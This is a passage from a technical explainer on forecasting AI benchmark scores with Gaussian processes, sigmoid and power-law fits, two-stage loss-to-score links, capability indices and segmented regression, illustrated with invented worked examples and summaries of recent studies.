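Here $s$ is how much scores typically differ from the prior mean, and $\ell$, the length scale, is the distance in $z$ over which scores stay similar. With $\ell = 1$, the correlation between two models' scores is 0.61 if the models are one unit of $z$ apart, 0.14 at two units and 0.01 at three.

The prediction at a new input $z$ is

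$$\hat{y}(z) = \mu + \mathbf{k}_z^{\top}(K + \tau^2 I)^{-1}(\mathbf{y} - \mu\mathbf{1}),$$

where $\mathbf{y}$ holds the observed scores, $K$ holds the covariances between the observed models, $\mathbf{k}_z$ holds the covariances between the new model and each observed one, and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the measurement noise. The symbols $I$ and $\mathbf{1}$ are the identity matrix and a column of ones. In words, the prediction starts at the prior mean and adds a weighted sum of the observed deviations from it. The variance of the prediction is

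$$v(z) = s^2 - \mathbf{k}_z^{\top}(K + \tau^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_z.$$

Far outside the data, every entry of $\mathbf{k}_z$ approaches zero, so the weighted sum vanishes, the prediction returns to $\mu$ and the variance returns to $s^2$. On the six invented scores, with $\ell = 1$, no noise and a prior mean of 35% (the average score), the prediction is 55% at $z = 26$, 39% at 27 and 35% at 28. The Gaussian process forecasts a fall even though the scores have been climbing, because this covariance function does not make trends continue. With $s = 20$ points, its 95% interval at $z = 26$ runs from about 27% to 82%, which is wide but still misses the true value of 85%.

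The prior mean can also create a jump that the data do not support. If the forecaster has only the four flat scores and sets $\mu$ to 50%, the prediction at $z = 26$ is about 50%. If the forecaster replaces the constant $\mu$ with a straight line or a sigmoid, long-range predictions return to that curve and have the weaknesses described above.

Within the range of the data, a Gaussian process with one length scale for the whole range smooths away part of a jump. Suppose two models differ in compute by a factor of 1.6, or 0.2 units of $z$, and score 25% and 65%. With $\ell = 1$ and $s = 20$, the typical difference between two models this close is about 4 points under the Gaussian process, so a difference of 40 points is ten times the typical size. If the scores have a noise of 2 points and the prior mean is 45%, the process attributes part of the difference to noise and estimates the true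 scores as 32% and 58%, which reduces the jump by about a third.

A shorter length scale would preserve the jump, but it would also let the function vary quickly on the flat part, where it should not, and make predictions return to the prior mean sooner. Forecasters usually pick the length scale that makes the observed scores most probable. With one jump in an otherwise smooth range, that length scale is too long for the jump and too short for the flat part.

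### Curves that agree on the data and then part

Recent work on reinforcement learning shows how much the formula matters in practice. The curves in this work follow a single model over the course of training, so their input is reinforcement learning compute instead of pretraining compute.

Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours. Every 100 training steps, they measured its success rate on 1,000 held-out problems from the same dataset, with 16 attempts at each. They fitted a sigmoid to the scores up to 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000. The later scores closely followed the curve.

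On the same run, the power law fitted to scores between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours predicted a ceiling of 100% success, while the real curve was levelling off near 65%. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the predicted ceiling to 74%. The sigmoid's ceiling was 64.5% with either starting point. The power law gave the right ceiling only when the researchers fitted it to late training alone, for example from 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours.

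The successful forecast covered the part of the curve that was easy to predict. The fitted midpoint was about 10,900 GPU-hours and the fitted exponent was 1.70, so the run had already made about 93% of its predicted rise by 50,000 GPU-hours and would have made 98% by 100,000. The researchers had seen the score accelerate and then slow down before they made the forecast, whereas the four flat scores in the invented example show neither change.

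Khatri and colleagues also left the beginning of training out of the fit. During roughly the first pass through the training problems, which took about 1,500 GPU-hours in most runs, the score rose quickly and almost in a straight line before following the sigmoid. They describe the cutoff as a rule of thumb. In their stable runs, including the early scores hardly changed the fit, but less stable runs often flattened early or left the curve for a while. Dropping the early scores is reasonable when later scores show that they were unrepresentative, but a forecaster still in that early phase has only the scores that this procedure would discard.

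Some training methods broke down. The baseline method, for example, became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of the model's answers exceeded the length limit. A sigmoid never falls, so it cannot represent such a collapse, even if it fits the earlier scores well.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the sigmoid with the straight line in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters, one on mathematics problems and the other on the same problems plus some programming. They fitted both formulas to the scores from the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Over the first 200 steps, the two fits were often almost indistinguishable.

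After step 200, the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line. The run with added programming levelled off. The sigmoid better predicted its scores on MATH500 and AIME (two sets of mathematics problems), a planning benchmark and the average of all benchmarks, while the straight line increasingly overestimated them. Both formulas were less reliable for programming and planning than for mathematics, and individual benchmarks followed the curves less closely than the average did.

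We should expect this agreement within the data, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough range. A sigmoid that runs from 0% to 100% stays within half a percentage point of a straight line as it climbs from 30% to 70%. If log compute then increases by the same amount again, the sigmoid reaches 93% and the line reaches 110%.

Cheng and colleagues also tried to derive the formulas from a simplified mathematical model of training, in which a language model picks a reasoning strategy and then carries it out. They proved that both the sigmoid and the straight line approximate this process over a limited range, with an error that shrinks at least as fast as the square of the range's width. This explains why both curves fit, but neither formula had the smaller error bound in every case, so the theory gives no general reason to prefer one of them beyond that range.

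Even among S-shaped curves, the data may not favour any particular formula. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed group, tracks how much AI agents improve when they work on a task for many hours and receive feedback. Five leading models attempted 134 tasks for 12 hours each, with longer runs on some tasks. The researchers fitted several formulas relating the average scores to working time.

| Formula | Typical error (points out of 100) |
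|---|---|
| Log-sigmoid | 0.390 |
| Log-probit | 0.398 |
| Log-Gompertz | 0.402 |
| Weibull | 0.404 |
| Straight line in log time | 0.717 |

The errors of the four S-shaped curves differ by at most 0.014 points. The straight line fits noticeably worse, but it has only two parameters, while the others have three. The researchers measured these errors on the same scores they used for fitting, so the errors do not show which formula would forecast best.

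The differences can be large at the ends of the curves. For example, a log-sigmoid with an exponent of 1 and a log-Gompertz curve can have the same ceiling, the same halfway time and the same slope at that time. At a twentieth of the halfway time, the log-sigmoid has reached 4.8% of its ceiling and the log-Gompertz curve 0.2%. A forecaster with only early scores would therefore predict quite different rises with the two formulas, even though both might fit the complete curve about equally well.

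*EdgeBench* tested the log-sigmoid as a forecast by fitting it to the first 6.5 hours of each model's average score and predicting the remaining 5.5 hours. The typical error was below one point. But the smooth curve appears only in the average over many tasks. On single tasks, agents sometimes made no progress for hours and then improved abruptly, and the fit became steadily worse as the average included fewer tasks. An accurate forecast of the average may be of little help if a decision depends on one dangerous task.

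### Four curves tested on newer models

Zhang and colleagues ran a broader comparison using thousands of openly available models and estimates of their pretraining compute. They divided the models on a public leaderboard into four periods, the first covering mid-2024 and earlier and the last covering early 2025. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted curves to one period and tested them on the next, which gave three tests per benchmark.

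They fitted each curve to the upper edge of the scores using pinball loss, a penalty that counts a point above the curve about 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it. They compared four kinds of curve. The constant gives every model the same limit regardless of compute. The binned version sets a separate limit for each band of compute. The spline can bend in several places but never falls, and the sigmoid has the four parameters described above.

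| Curve | Calibration error, same period | Calibration error, next period |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 4.12 points | 3.60 points |
| Binned | 1.66 points | 2.81 points |
| Spline | 1.83 points | 2.41 points |
| Sigmoid | 1.84 points | 2.21 points |

Calibration error is the difference between the intended 98% and the share of models that fell on or below the curve. The binned version matched its own period best but lost more accuracy on the next period than the spline or the sigmoid did. This is mild overfitting, which means fitting chance patterns in the data. The sigmoid did best on newer models, but it led the spline by only 0.2 points, and the two were practically equal on pinball loss. Using compute in some way clearly helped, while the exact smooth shape mattered much less.

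Calibration error depends on how many models exceed the curve, but not by how much. A sigmoid with a calibration error of 2.21 points could be 1 or 15 benchmark points away from the true edge. Pinball loss accounts for distance, but it combines all the errors into one number, so you can't tell from it whether they occur at low or high compute.

On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, attainable scores kept rising, mainly among models with a lot of compute, and the old curve failed most clearly in the earliest test. Zhang and colleagues also fitted attainable scores as a function of parameter count and release date. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the fitted score is 3% for the earliest releases in the data and 94% for the latest. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, it is 15% and 52%. These fitted values are not measurements of one model, but they show how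 far a score can move at a fixed size.

The comparison does not test extrapolation in compute, because the newer models' compute lay within the range that the two periods shared. In the invented data set, the equivalent would be fitting a curve to the six scores and testing it on a newer model at $z = 24.5$. The sigmoid's advantage over the other curves is therefore evidence about later models with compute in the same range, and the forecast at $z = 26$ remains untested.

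## Does predicting a smoother quantity first remove the jump?

Two-stage prediction can forecast a jump if the score depends on a quantity that changes smoothly and the forecaster knows how the benchmark converts that quantity into a score. The forecaster extrapolates the smooth quantity, which has a visible trend, and then converts the result into a score. The predicted score still jumps, because the conversion produces the jump.

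The first stage relates an intermediate quantity $h$, such as loss, to training compute $C$. The forecaster measures $h$ on existing systems, fits a curve $\hat{h}(C)$ and extends it to the larger system. The second stage is a link function $g$, which converts $h$ into a score. The forecaster either works out $g$ from the scoring rule or fits it to systems with known values of both $h$ and the score. The prediction is

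$$\hat{y}(C) = g(\hat{h}(C)).$$

In the ten-step task, the scores at $10^{20}$ and $10^{21}$ FLOP are about 0% and 0.6%, and a straight line through them predicts about 3% at $10^{25}$ FLOP. The step failure rates at the same two points are 80% and 40%. If the forecaster extends these instead, halving the rate with each tenfold increase in compute, the rate reaches 2.5% at $10^{25}$ FLOP and the predicted score is $0.975^{10}$, or 77.6%, which is correct.

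The forecaster had to know that the failure rate halves, and two measurements can't establish that. A straight line through the two measured rates, 80% and 40%, would reach zero at $10^{22}$ FLOP and predict a perfect score from there on. The forecaster also had to know that the task needs all ten steps and that they fail independently. With a failure rate of 2.5% per step, the score would be 75% if no attempt contained more than one failure, and 97.5% if the steps always failed together. With a failure rate of 20%, the score could be anywhere from 0% to 80%, and would be 10.7% if the steps failed independently.

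The link can also magnify errors from the first stage. An error in $\hat{h}$ changes the predicted score by roughly that error times the slope of $g$. If $q$ is the failure rate, the ten-step score is $(1-q)^{10}$ and its slope is $-10(1-q)^9$. An error of one percentage point in $q$ therefore moves the score by about 1.3 points when $q$ is 20%, but by about 8 points when $q$ is 2.5%.

### The loss on the correct answer

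On multiple-choice benchmarks, a common intermediate quantity is the model's loss on the text of the correct answer. This is more directly related to the benchmark than pretraining loss, which averages over all kinds of text. Meta used it in 2024 to forecast scores for its Llama 3 models. Its researchers first related this loss to training compute, then converted it into accuracy with an S-shaped curve, according to Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*.

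Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, developed a version that needs little compute. They measure a "ladder" of small models and use the trend to predict the performance of a larger one. According to Krajewski and colleagues, the ladders gave strong fits on multiple-choice benchmarks. It is less clear what to measure when the model has to write a program or a free-form answer, because many different texts may be correct.

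Krajewski and colleagues write the S-shaped link as

$$g(L) = b + \frac{a}{1 + e^{-k(L - L_0)}},$$

where $L$ is the loss on the correct answer, $b$ is the floor, $a$ is the height of the rise, $L_0$ is the midpoint, and $k$ is negative because a lower loss brings a higher score. If every model in the ladder scores at chance, the data do not determine $a$, $k$ or $L_0$, just as four flat scores do not determine a sigmoid in compute. The larger models in the ladder have to answer some questions better than chance before the forecaster can fit the link.

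The loss forecast can also be wrong. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models with 4 million to 268 million parameters and tried many combinations of hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training. They fitted a law for loss to models of up to 34 million parameters and tested it on the largest. They could see no law with 4 or 16 combinations per size, but 256 gave an accurate one. Predictions at much larger scales depend mostly on the estimate of the loss that would remain at infinite scale, which varied widely when they repeated the fit on independent samples of 128 runs.

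They also rely on earlier evidence that models with equal pretraining loss have equal capabilities, but only if the pretraining data stay the same. A developer who changes the data between the small models and the large one therefore can't assume that the same relationship between loss and capabilities still applies.

### Wrong answers gain probability too

A larger model can give the right option more probability than a smaller model does and still choose a wrong one. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 2% and each of three wrong options 1%, with the remaining 95% spread over other text. The right option has 40% of the four options' total, more than any other, so the model chooses it. A larger model gives the right option 4%, one wrong option 5% and the other two 1% each. The loss on the right option falls from 3.9 to 3.2, but the right option's share of the total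 also falls, to 36%, and the model chooses the wrong option that has 5%.

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues measured how much this weakens the relation between compute and scores. They tested five families of open models, with up to 13 billion parameters, on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between compute and the result across the models in a family. A correlation of 1 means the two always rise together.

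On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the researchers used the log probability of the right answer. After they divided the right answer's probability by the total for the listed options, only about 40% of questions had a correlation that high. Marking each answer right or wrong reduced the correlations further. The Brier score is continuous, but it did not restore the high correlations because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

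These correlations are for single questions, and a benchmark averages over hundreds of them, so some of the fluctuations cancel. Krajewski and colleagues found that an S-shaped function of the log probability, the evaluation loss or the Brier score explained more than 95% of the variation in benchmark accuracy. Fitting such a function to averages is therefore more reasonable than the results for single questions suggest. But the fluctuations would not cancel if larger models began to favour the same kind of tempting wrong answer on many questions.

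A forecaster could also extrapolate the probabilities of the wrong options and compare them with that of the right option. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that this might work, since the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to change together as compute grows. This approach would require several forecasts per question instead of one, and where two options are nearly tied, small errors in those forecasts would determine which option is predicted to be more probable.

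### Success rates too small for an ordinary test

If a system has to write its own answer and guessing almost never works, a score of 0% may hide a small chance of success. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, measured such chances by repeated sampling. With their method, PassUntil, a researcher generates answers to a question until $r$ of them have passed, counts the attempts $K$, and estimates the probability of success as

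$$\mathrm{PU} = \frac{r}{K}.$$

They set $r$ to 1 or 2 and stopped after a large number of attempts, such as 100,000. In the ten-step example, a model at $10^{21}$ FLOP succeeds about once in 165 attempts, so this method would easily measure its success rate. A model at $10^{20}$ FLOP succeeds about once in ten million attempts and would nearly always reach the 100,000-attempt limit.

An estimate from one success ($r = 1$) is also rough. If the true chance is 1 in 100,000, the average of $1/K$ is more than 11 times the true chance, because an occasional early success produces a very large value. With $r = 2$, the average estimate is about twice the true chance.

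Hu and colleagues derived a curve for the success rate from the usual law for loss. The probability of writing a particular correct answer is the product of the probabilities of its pieces. If the loss on piece $i$ is $c_i N^{-\alpha}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, multiplying the probabilities gives

$$P(N) = \exp\left(-\sum_i c_i N^{-\alpha}\right) = \exp(-cN^{-\alpha}).$$

A longer answer has a larger $c$, so its success rate rises at a larger model size. Taking logarithms twice gives $\log(-\log P) = \log c - \alpha \log N$, which is a straight line in $\log N$. The derivation assumes that one correct answer accounts for nearly all of the success probability, and that the loss on every piece falls at the same rate and would eventually reach zero.

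The researchers trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one on computer code and the other on a mixture of code and general text. They used the smaller models to predict how the largest would perform. They report that their prediction for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, differed from the measured result by 0.05%. However, the extrapolation was short, because the series included a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the largest model used at most about 2.6 times the compute of the largest one in the fit.

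Their formula is close, but not identical, to the rule in the ten-step example. A forecaster who measured the success rates at $10^{20}$ and $10^{21}$ FLOP exactly and drew the straight line that the formula implies, with compute in place of model size, would predict 95% at $10^{25}$ FLOP instead of 77.6%. A line fitted to the rates at $10^{21}$ and $10^{22}$ FLOP would give 83%. More precise measurement reveals the early trend, but the forecaster still has to choose a curve to extend it.

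Hu and colleagues also found real tasks on which performance improved smoothly but at an increasing rate, so the straight line would have predicted too little improvement. They ruled out one explanation based on multi-step reasoning and suggested that models might develop several internal mechanisms for the same task. PassUntil works only on tasks where guessing earns no credit, because lucky guesses on a four-option test, for example, would hide the small improvements it is meant to detect.

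Questions on a test vary in difficulty, which makes it harder to convert the smoother quantity back to a score. According to Krajewski and colleagues, OpenAI forecast GPT-4's coding performance with the average logarithm of its success rates. Two problems with success rates of 1% and 100% have the same average logarithm as two problems at 10% each, but the first pair gives a score of 50.5% and the second gives 10%. To avoid this ambiguity, Hu and colleagues propose fitting a curve to each question and averaging the predicted success rates.

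### Following an expert's solution

A model that can't solve a problem may still recognise parts of the solution. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, used this to build intermediate quantities for harder tasks. They give the tested model a solution written by a human expert or a stronger model, and record the probabilities that the tested model assigns to each next token (a short piece of text, such as a word or part of one). The tested model does not write an answer.

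Patel and colleagues compute ten measures for each token, including how highly the model ranks the expert's token, whether that token is among its top five choices, and how uncertain the model is overall. They average each measure in eight ways, for example by giving more weight to rare tokens or to places where the model is uncertain. This gives 80 proxy metrics for each model and task.

The proxies contain information that general loss lacks. Across 18 models from several families and six difficult reasoning benchmarks, loss on web text had an average rank correlation of 0.36 with the benchmark scores, while a combination of proxies reached 0.81 on benchmarks left out of the fit. So loss is a weak basis for comparing models from different developers, though it can work well within one family.

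To test forecasts over time, Patel and colleagues used saved copies of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They fitted curves to copies from the first 80,000 training steps and predicted accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far into training.

| Input to the accuracy curve | Average error | Number of benchmarks with the smallest error |
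|---|---|---|
| Proxy metric | 2.4 points | 5 of 10 |
| Loss on web text | 5.9 points | 3 of 10 |
| Training compute | 5.5 points | 2 of 10 |

The proxy more than halved the average error, but it missed by 6.9 points on OpenBookQA, a science test, where the curve based on compute was almost exact. On HellaSwag, which tests choosing the most plausible continuation, the proxy missed by 0.3 points and the loss curve by 9.4.

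These curves relate the proxy to accuracy, so the result mainly tests the second stage. Patel and colleagues tested the first stage separately on the six reasoning benchmarks. They fitted the proxy's trend up to 350,000 steps and extended it to about four times the compute. The typical error was 3% of the proxy's range during training. They did not convert these forecasts into predictions of accuracy.

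All the forecasts also follow a single model during its training, so the 18-fold range is not evidence about a model 18 times larger. The best proxy differed between tasks. The researchers chose the proxies that extrapolated best within the early data. This is fair, but those proxies could become less accurate if later training changes which parts of a solution matter.

### The case for fitting the score directly

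Krajewski and colleagues, most of whom work at Apple, argue that the intermediate quantity often makes forecasts worse. They first rescale a multiple-choice score $Q$ so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

$$Q' = \frac{Q - Q_{\text{random}}}{1 - Q_{\text{random}}}.$$

They then fit a power law to the negative logarithm of the result,

$$-\log Q' = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}},$$

where $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants for each benchmark. Unlike a power law fitted to the score itself, this one gives an S-shaped score.

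The researchers ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and tested the models on twelve benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. To compare methods, they fitted every curve to models trained with up to $6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP and predicted the performance of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute.

| Method | Average relative error | Average absolute error |
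|---|---|---|
| Direct power law | 2.0% | 1.5 points |
| Direct curve with one break | 2.7% | 2.0 points |
| Two-stage, straight-line link | 6.7% | 4.4 points |
| Two-stage, S-shaped link | 6.4% | 4.7 points |

A separate list of results by benchmark gives a higher average error for the same direct power law, 4.7% or 2.0 points. The errors range from 0.5 points on SciQ, a science test, to 5.6 points on GSM8K, the set of math word problems. Even with these higher errors, the direct law did better than the two-stage methods.

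Krajewski and colleagues attribute the two-stage methods' worse extrapolation to compounding errors, since a mistake in the predicted loss passes through the link and may grow. They add that two-stage curves often fit the training data better but extrapolate worse. On average, however, the direct methods also fitted the training data better, with an $R^2$ of about 0.99 compared with 0.94 and 0.97 for the two-stage methods. The two links they chose may therefore have described the data poorly, in which case a better link could close some of the gap.

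The direct law is also more like two-stage prediction than its name suggests. It has the same form as the curve that Hu and colleagues derived from loss, with compute in place of model size. The quantity $A/C^{\alpha}$ falls smoothly, and an exponential function converts it into a score. The forecaster chooses that function in advance and estimates everything in a single fit. If the function is right, having fewer free parameters leaves less room for error.

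In the ten-step example, the direct law works well once scores have risen well above zero. Fitted to 10.7% at $10^{22}$ FLOP and 34.9% at $10^{23}$ FLOP, it predicts 79% at $10^{25}$ FLOP, close to the true 77.6%. The forecaster doesn't need to inspect individual steps, but has to wait for models that already solve a good share of the tasks. The step failure rates were informative earlier.

Krajewski and colleagues similarly exclude from the fit any model that scored less than 5 points above chance. They acknowledge that extrapolation becomes reliable only above an amount of compute that varies by task. Their evidence favours direct fits for extrapolating a rise that has already begun, but they did not test whether such fits can forecast a rise from scores that are all at chance.

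The main comparison also holds the training recipe constant, with 20 tokens of training text per parameter. When the researchers extended the law to other ratios, the average error on held-out models was 1.8 points. Models trained only on ordinary web text stayed at chance in mathematics and programming. The researchers did not test how instruction tuning or other post-training would change the curves, and a forecast for a finished product would have to account for those changes.

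### Inferring capability from many benchmarks

Outside forecasters rarely know a developer's training loss, but they can often find published scores. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) infers a latent capability from such scores with principal component analysis, which replaces a table of related scores with a few weighted sums that preserve most of the differences between models. One sum might give weight to nearly every benchmark and act as a measure of general ability, and another might separate mathematics from factual knowledge.

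Within a family of models trained in a similar way, each component rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. For family $f$, this can be written as

$$h = a_f + b_f \log C,$$

where $a_f$ and $b_f$ allow some families to use compute more efficiently than others. The forecaster uses this line for the first stage and fits the link from $h$ to a harder benchmark on models from all the families together. Pooling matters because a single family may contain only four or five models, too few to fit a reliable curve.

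Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, reduce capability to one number. Their model, which is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, predicts the score of system $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

$$\hat{y}_{mb} = \sigma(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)).$$

Here $C_m$ is the system's capability (not its compute), $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is the slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A system whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Easy and hard benchmarks share one scale, so the formula can predict a system's score on a hard benchmark even if nobody has tested it there.

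Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty would leave all predictions unchanged, and so would doubling both while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the scale by assigning a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1 to WinoGrande, a test in which models choose the right word to fill a gap in a sentence. They fitted the other values to 1,324 scores from 179 systems on 38 benchmarks.

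Their capability estimate for the original GPT-4 is 1.60, so its predicted WinoGrande score is $\sigma(1.60) = 1/(1 + e^{-1.60})$, or 83%. Frontier capability had been rising by about 0.55 units a year, and GPT-5 was at 2.65 in late 2025. The table adds an invented, harder benchmark with difficulty 3 and slope 4.

| System | Capability | Predicted score on WinoGrande | Predicted score on the invented benchmark |
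|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 83% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 89% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning setting) | 2.65 | 93% | 20% |
| One further year on the trend | 3.20 | 96% | 69% |

The score on the invented benchmark rises by 49 points in the last year, although capability grows no faster than before. Ho and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67 units a year for the trend, and these rates would give scores of 60% and 78%. This range includes only the uncertainty in the trend, as if the difficulty and slope were known exactly.

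A forecaster could also predict capability from training compute. In three families of Meta's Llama models, a tenfold increase in training compute added about 0.28 to 0.46 units of capability. If the same applied to GPT-5, a successor trained with ten times the compute would score between 43% and 61% on the invented benchmark. Better methods would raise the score further. Ho and colleagues estimate that they add about 0.3 units a year at constant compute, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 0.5.

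The researchers hid a tenth of the known scores at a time and predicted them from the rest, with a typical error of about 10 points. That is accurate enough to place a system roughly on the curve, but not to tell whether it would score 48% or 52%. Most of the hidden scores lay among similar ones, so this was a test of interpolation. A forecast for a future system adds the uncertainty of the capability trend, which Ho and colleagues also examine for signs of acceleration.

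### What a score near the floor or ceiling leaves open

A benchmark separates systems poorly near its floor and ceiling, as Epoch AI points out, and the Rosetta Stone formula shows how quickly the information disappears. Turning the formula round gives a capability estimate from a single score $y$:

$$C_m = D_b + \frac{1}{\alpha_b}\log\frac{y}{1-y}.$$

On the invented benchmark, scores of 49% and 51% correspond to capabilities of 2.99 and 3.01, but a score between 0% and 2% corresponds to any capability below about 2.03, a range that includes GPT-4 and every weaker system. Similarly, a score near 100% corresponds to a wide range of high capabilities. Other benchmarks are needed to distinguish systems at either extreme, and this only works if some systems have taken both the easier and the harder tests.

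The lowest scores also provide little information about a benchmark's slope and difficulty. Suppose GPT-5 scores 2% on a new test and every earlier system scores close to zero. Many combinations of slope and difficulty fit these scores, but they predict different scores for a system one year further along the trend.

| Slope | Difficulty that gives GPT-5 a score of 2% | Predicted score at capability 3.20 |
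|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.60 | 6% |
| 4 | 3.62 | 16% |
| 8 | 3.14 | 62% |

Exact measurements of earlier systems' scores would identify the slope, but in practice the scores may differ by less than one solved task. Ho and colleagues think this problem probably makes their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks too high, since few systems have scored well on them. If so, forecasts based on these estimates would predict the rise later than it happens.

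The formula also doesn't account for guessing. WinoGrande offers two options per question, so guessing earns 50%, but the formula has a floor of 0% and would give a very weak system a score well below that. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that some benchmarks have floors above 0% or ceilings below 100%. A forecaster can add both limits to the formula, but has to know them or estimate them from scores near each end.

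### When the link changes

A single link assumes that systems with equal capability get equal scores. Ho and colleagues found exceptions. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing software bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests recognising places from images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Developers may be concentrating on different skills, so a link fitted to one company's systems can give poor predictions for another's. Using more components, as Ruan and colleagues do, can capture some of these differences, but only if they show up in the existing benchmarks.

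A break in the capability trend causes a different kind of error. Ho and colleagues show that a straight line fitted in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's capabilities, probably because reasoning models arrived. The forecaster could correct such an error by measuring the new systems on other benchmarks, without changing the link.

A perfect forecast of capability can still produce a wrong score prediction if the relationship between capability and score changes. Suppose systems with capabilities of 2.00, 2.30 and 2.65 score 2%, 6% and 20% on a benchmark, as the curve with slope 4 and difficulty 3 predicts. If most of the remaining tasks need a skill that these systems lack, the score might level off at 30%. A system that reaches a capability of 3.20 exactly as forecast would then score 30% instead of the predicted 69%.

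The break can also cause the forecast to miss a rise in scores. If every task requires a skill that appears only at a capability of 3.00, every system below that level scores 0%, and the fitted link is flat. Extending the capability trend to 3.20 then gives a forecast of 0%, however precise the trend is. The loss threshold that Du and colleagues found on MMLU is a break of this kind.

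## How do piecewise models handle a break?

A piecewise model has separate parameters for each side of a break, so flat scores from before a jump do not lower the fitted trend after it. It can extrapolate well if several systems lie beyond the break. If only one does, the data barely constrain the new slope. If none does, the model continues the old trend, unless the forecaster adds an assumption about how often breaks occur.

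### Segmented regression

Segmented regression joins two straight lines at the break:

$$\hat{y} = b_0 + b_1 x + b_2 \max(0,\, x - t).$$

Here $x$ is the input, such as the logarithm of training compute, and $t$ is the position of the break. Below $t$ the last term is zero and the slope is $b_1$. Above $t$ the slope is $b_1 + b_2$.

If the forecaster knew $t$, ordinary least squares would give the other three numbers directly. Since $t$ is unknown, the forecaster usually runs a grid search, fitting the lines for many values of $t$ and keeping the value with the smallest sum of squared errors. In *MSR-CP*, a study of changes in monsoon rainfall, Ghosh and Maiti (2026) explain that the corner at $t$ rules out faster methods that rely on derivatives. They round the corner so that those methods work.

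The table shows part of such a search on the six invented scores, which stay at 25% up to $z = 23$ and then rise to 45% and 65%. The rule that generated them gives 85% at $z = 26$.

| Position of the break | Sum of squared errors | Prediction at $z = 26$ |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 280 | 67% |
| 22 | 126 | 74% |
| 23 | 0 | 85% |
| 24 | 160 | 93% |
| No break | 434 | 61% |

The search finds the right break and the right forecast, but the forecast depends almost entirely on the last two scores. A 2-point error in the last score, 67% instead of 65%, would move the best break to 23.1 and raise the forecast by 4 points, to 89%.

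### One score beyond the break

Without the sixth score, the forecaster has four scores of 25% and one of 45%. A break at 23 followed by a slope of 20 fits these five scores exactly. A break at 23.5 followed by a slope of 40 also fits them exactly, as does any other break from 23 up to, but not including, 24. The prediction at $z = 26$ is

$$25 + 20\,\frac{26 - t}{24 - t},$$

which is 85% for a break at 23 and 125% for a break at 23.5. It grows without limit as the break approaches 24.

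No system can score 125%, so the model needs a ceiling. Capping the predictions at 100% narrows the range at $z = 26$ to 85–100%. As with the sigmoid, the forecaster has to supply the ceiling, because it cannot be inferred from the five scores.

A hard cap is also unrealistic, since scores usually level off before they reach the ceiling. A forecaster can avoid the cap by putting the break in the trend of a latent capability and using an S-shaped link to convert capability into a score. The capability trend can then bend upwards without predicting a score above the ceiling.

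This form of segmented regression allows the slope to change at the break but not the level, because the two lines meet there. Ghosh and Maiti describe a more general version in which the level can also change. That version suits a sudden jump in scores, but it needs more data. A single score beyond the break is enough to estimate the second line's height but not its slope.

### Choosing the number of breaks

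Adding a break never makes the best fit worse, and with enough breaks the lines pass through every score. The size of the errors therefore cannot show how many breaks are real.

One remedy is a penalty for each extra parameter. The Bayesian information criterion, a common choice, is

$$n \ln\!\left(\frac{\text{SSE}}{n}\right) + k \ln n,$$

where $n$ is the number of scores, SSE is the sum of squared errors and $k$ is the number of parameters. Lower values are better. Suppose ten scores give an SSE of 120 with no break, 60 with one and 50 with two. Each break adds two parameters, a position and a change of slope, so the criterion comes to 29.5, 27.1 and 29.9. One break is worth its cost and the second is not.

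A forecaster can instead hold out the largest systems, fit models with different numbers of breaks to the rest, and keep the number that best predicts the held-out scores. This tests extrapolation directly, but it removes the scores that matter most from the fit. If the forecaster holds out the last of the six invented scores, a straight line predicts 41%, which is 24 points below the true 65%. A one-break model is exactly right if the program happens to place the break at 23, but 20 points too high if it places it at 23.5, so the correct model could look hardly better than the straight line.

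Statisticians also use formal tests for structural change. The Buishand range test, one of those that Ghosh and Maiti review, uses a running total of each score's deviation from the average. For the six scores, the average is 35% and the running total goes −10, −20, −30, −40, −30, 0. It is furthest from zero at the fourth score, the last before the rise. The test statistic is the range of the running total divided by the standard deviation of the scores, which is about 2.6 here.

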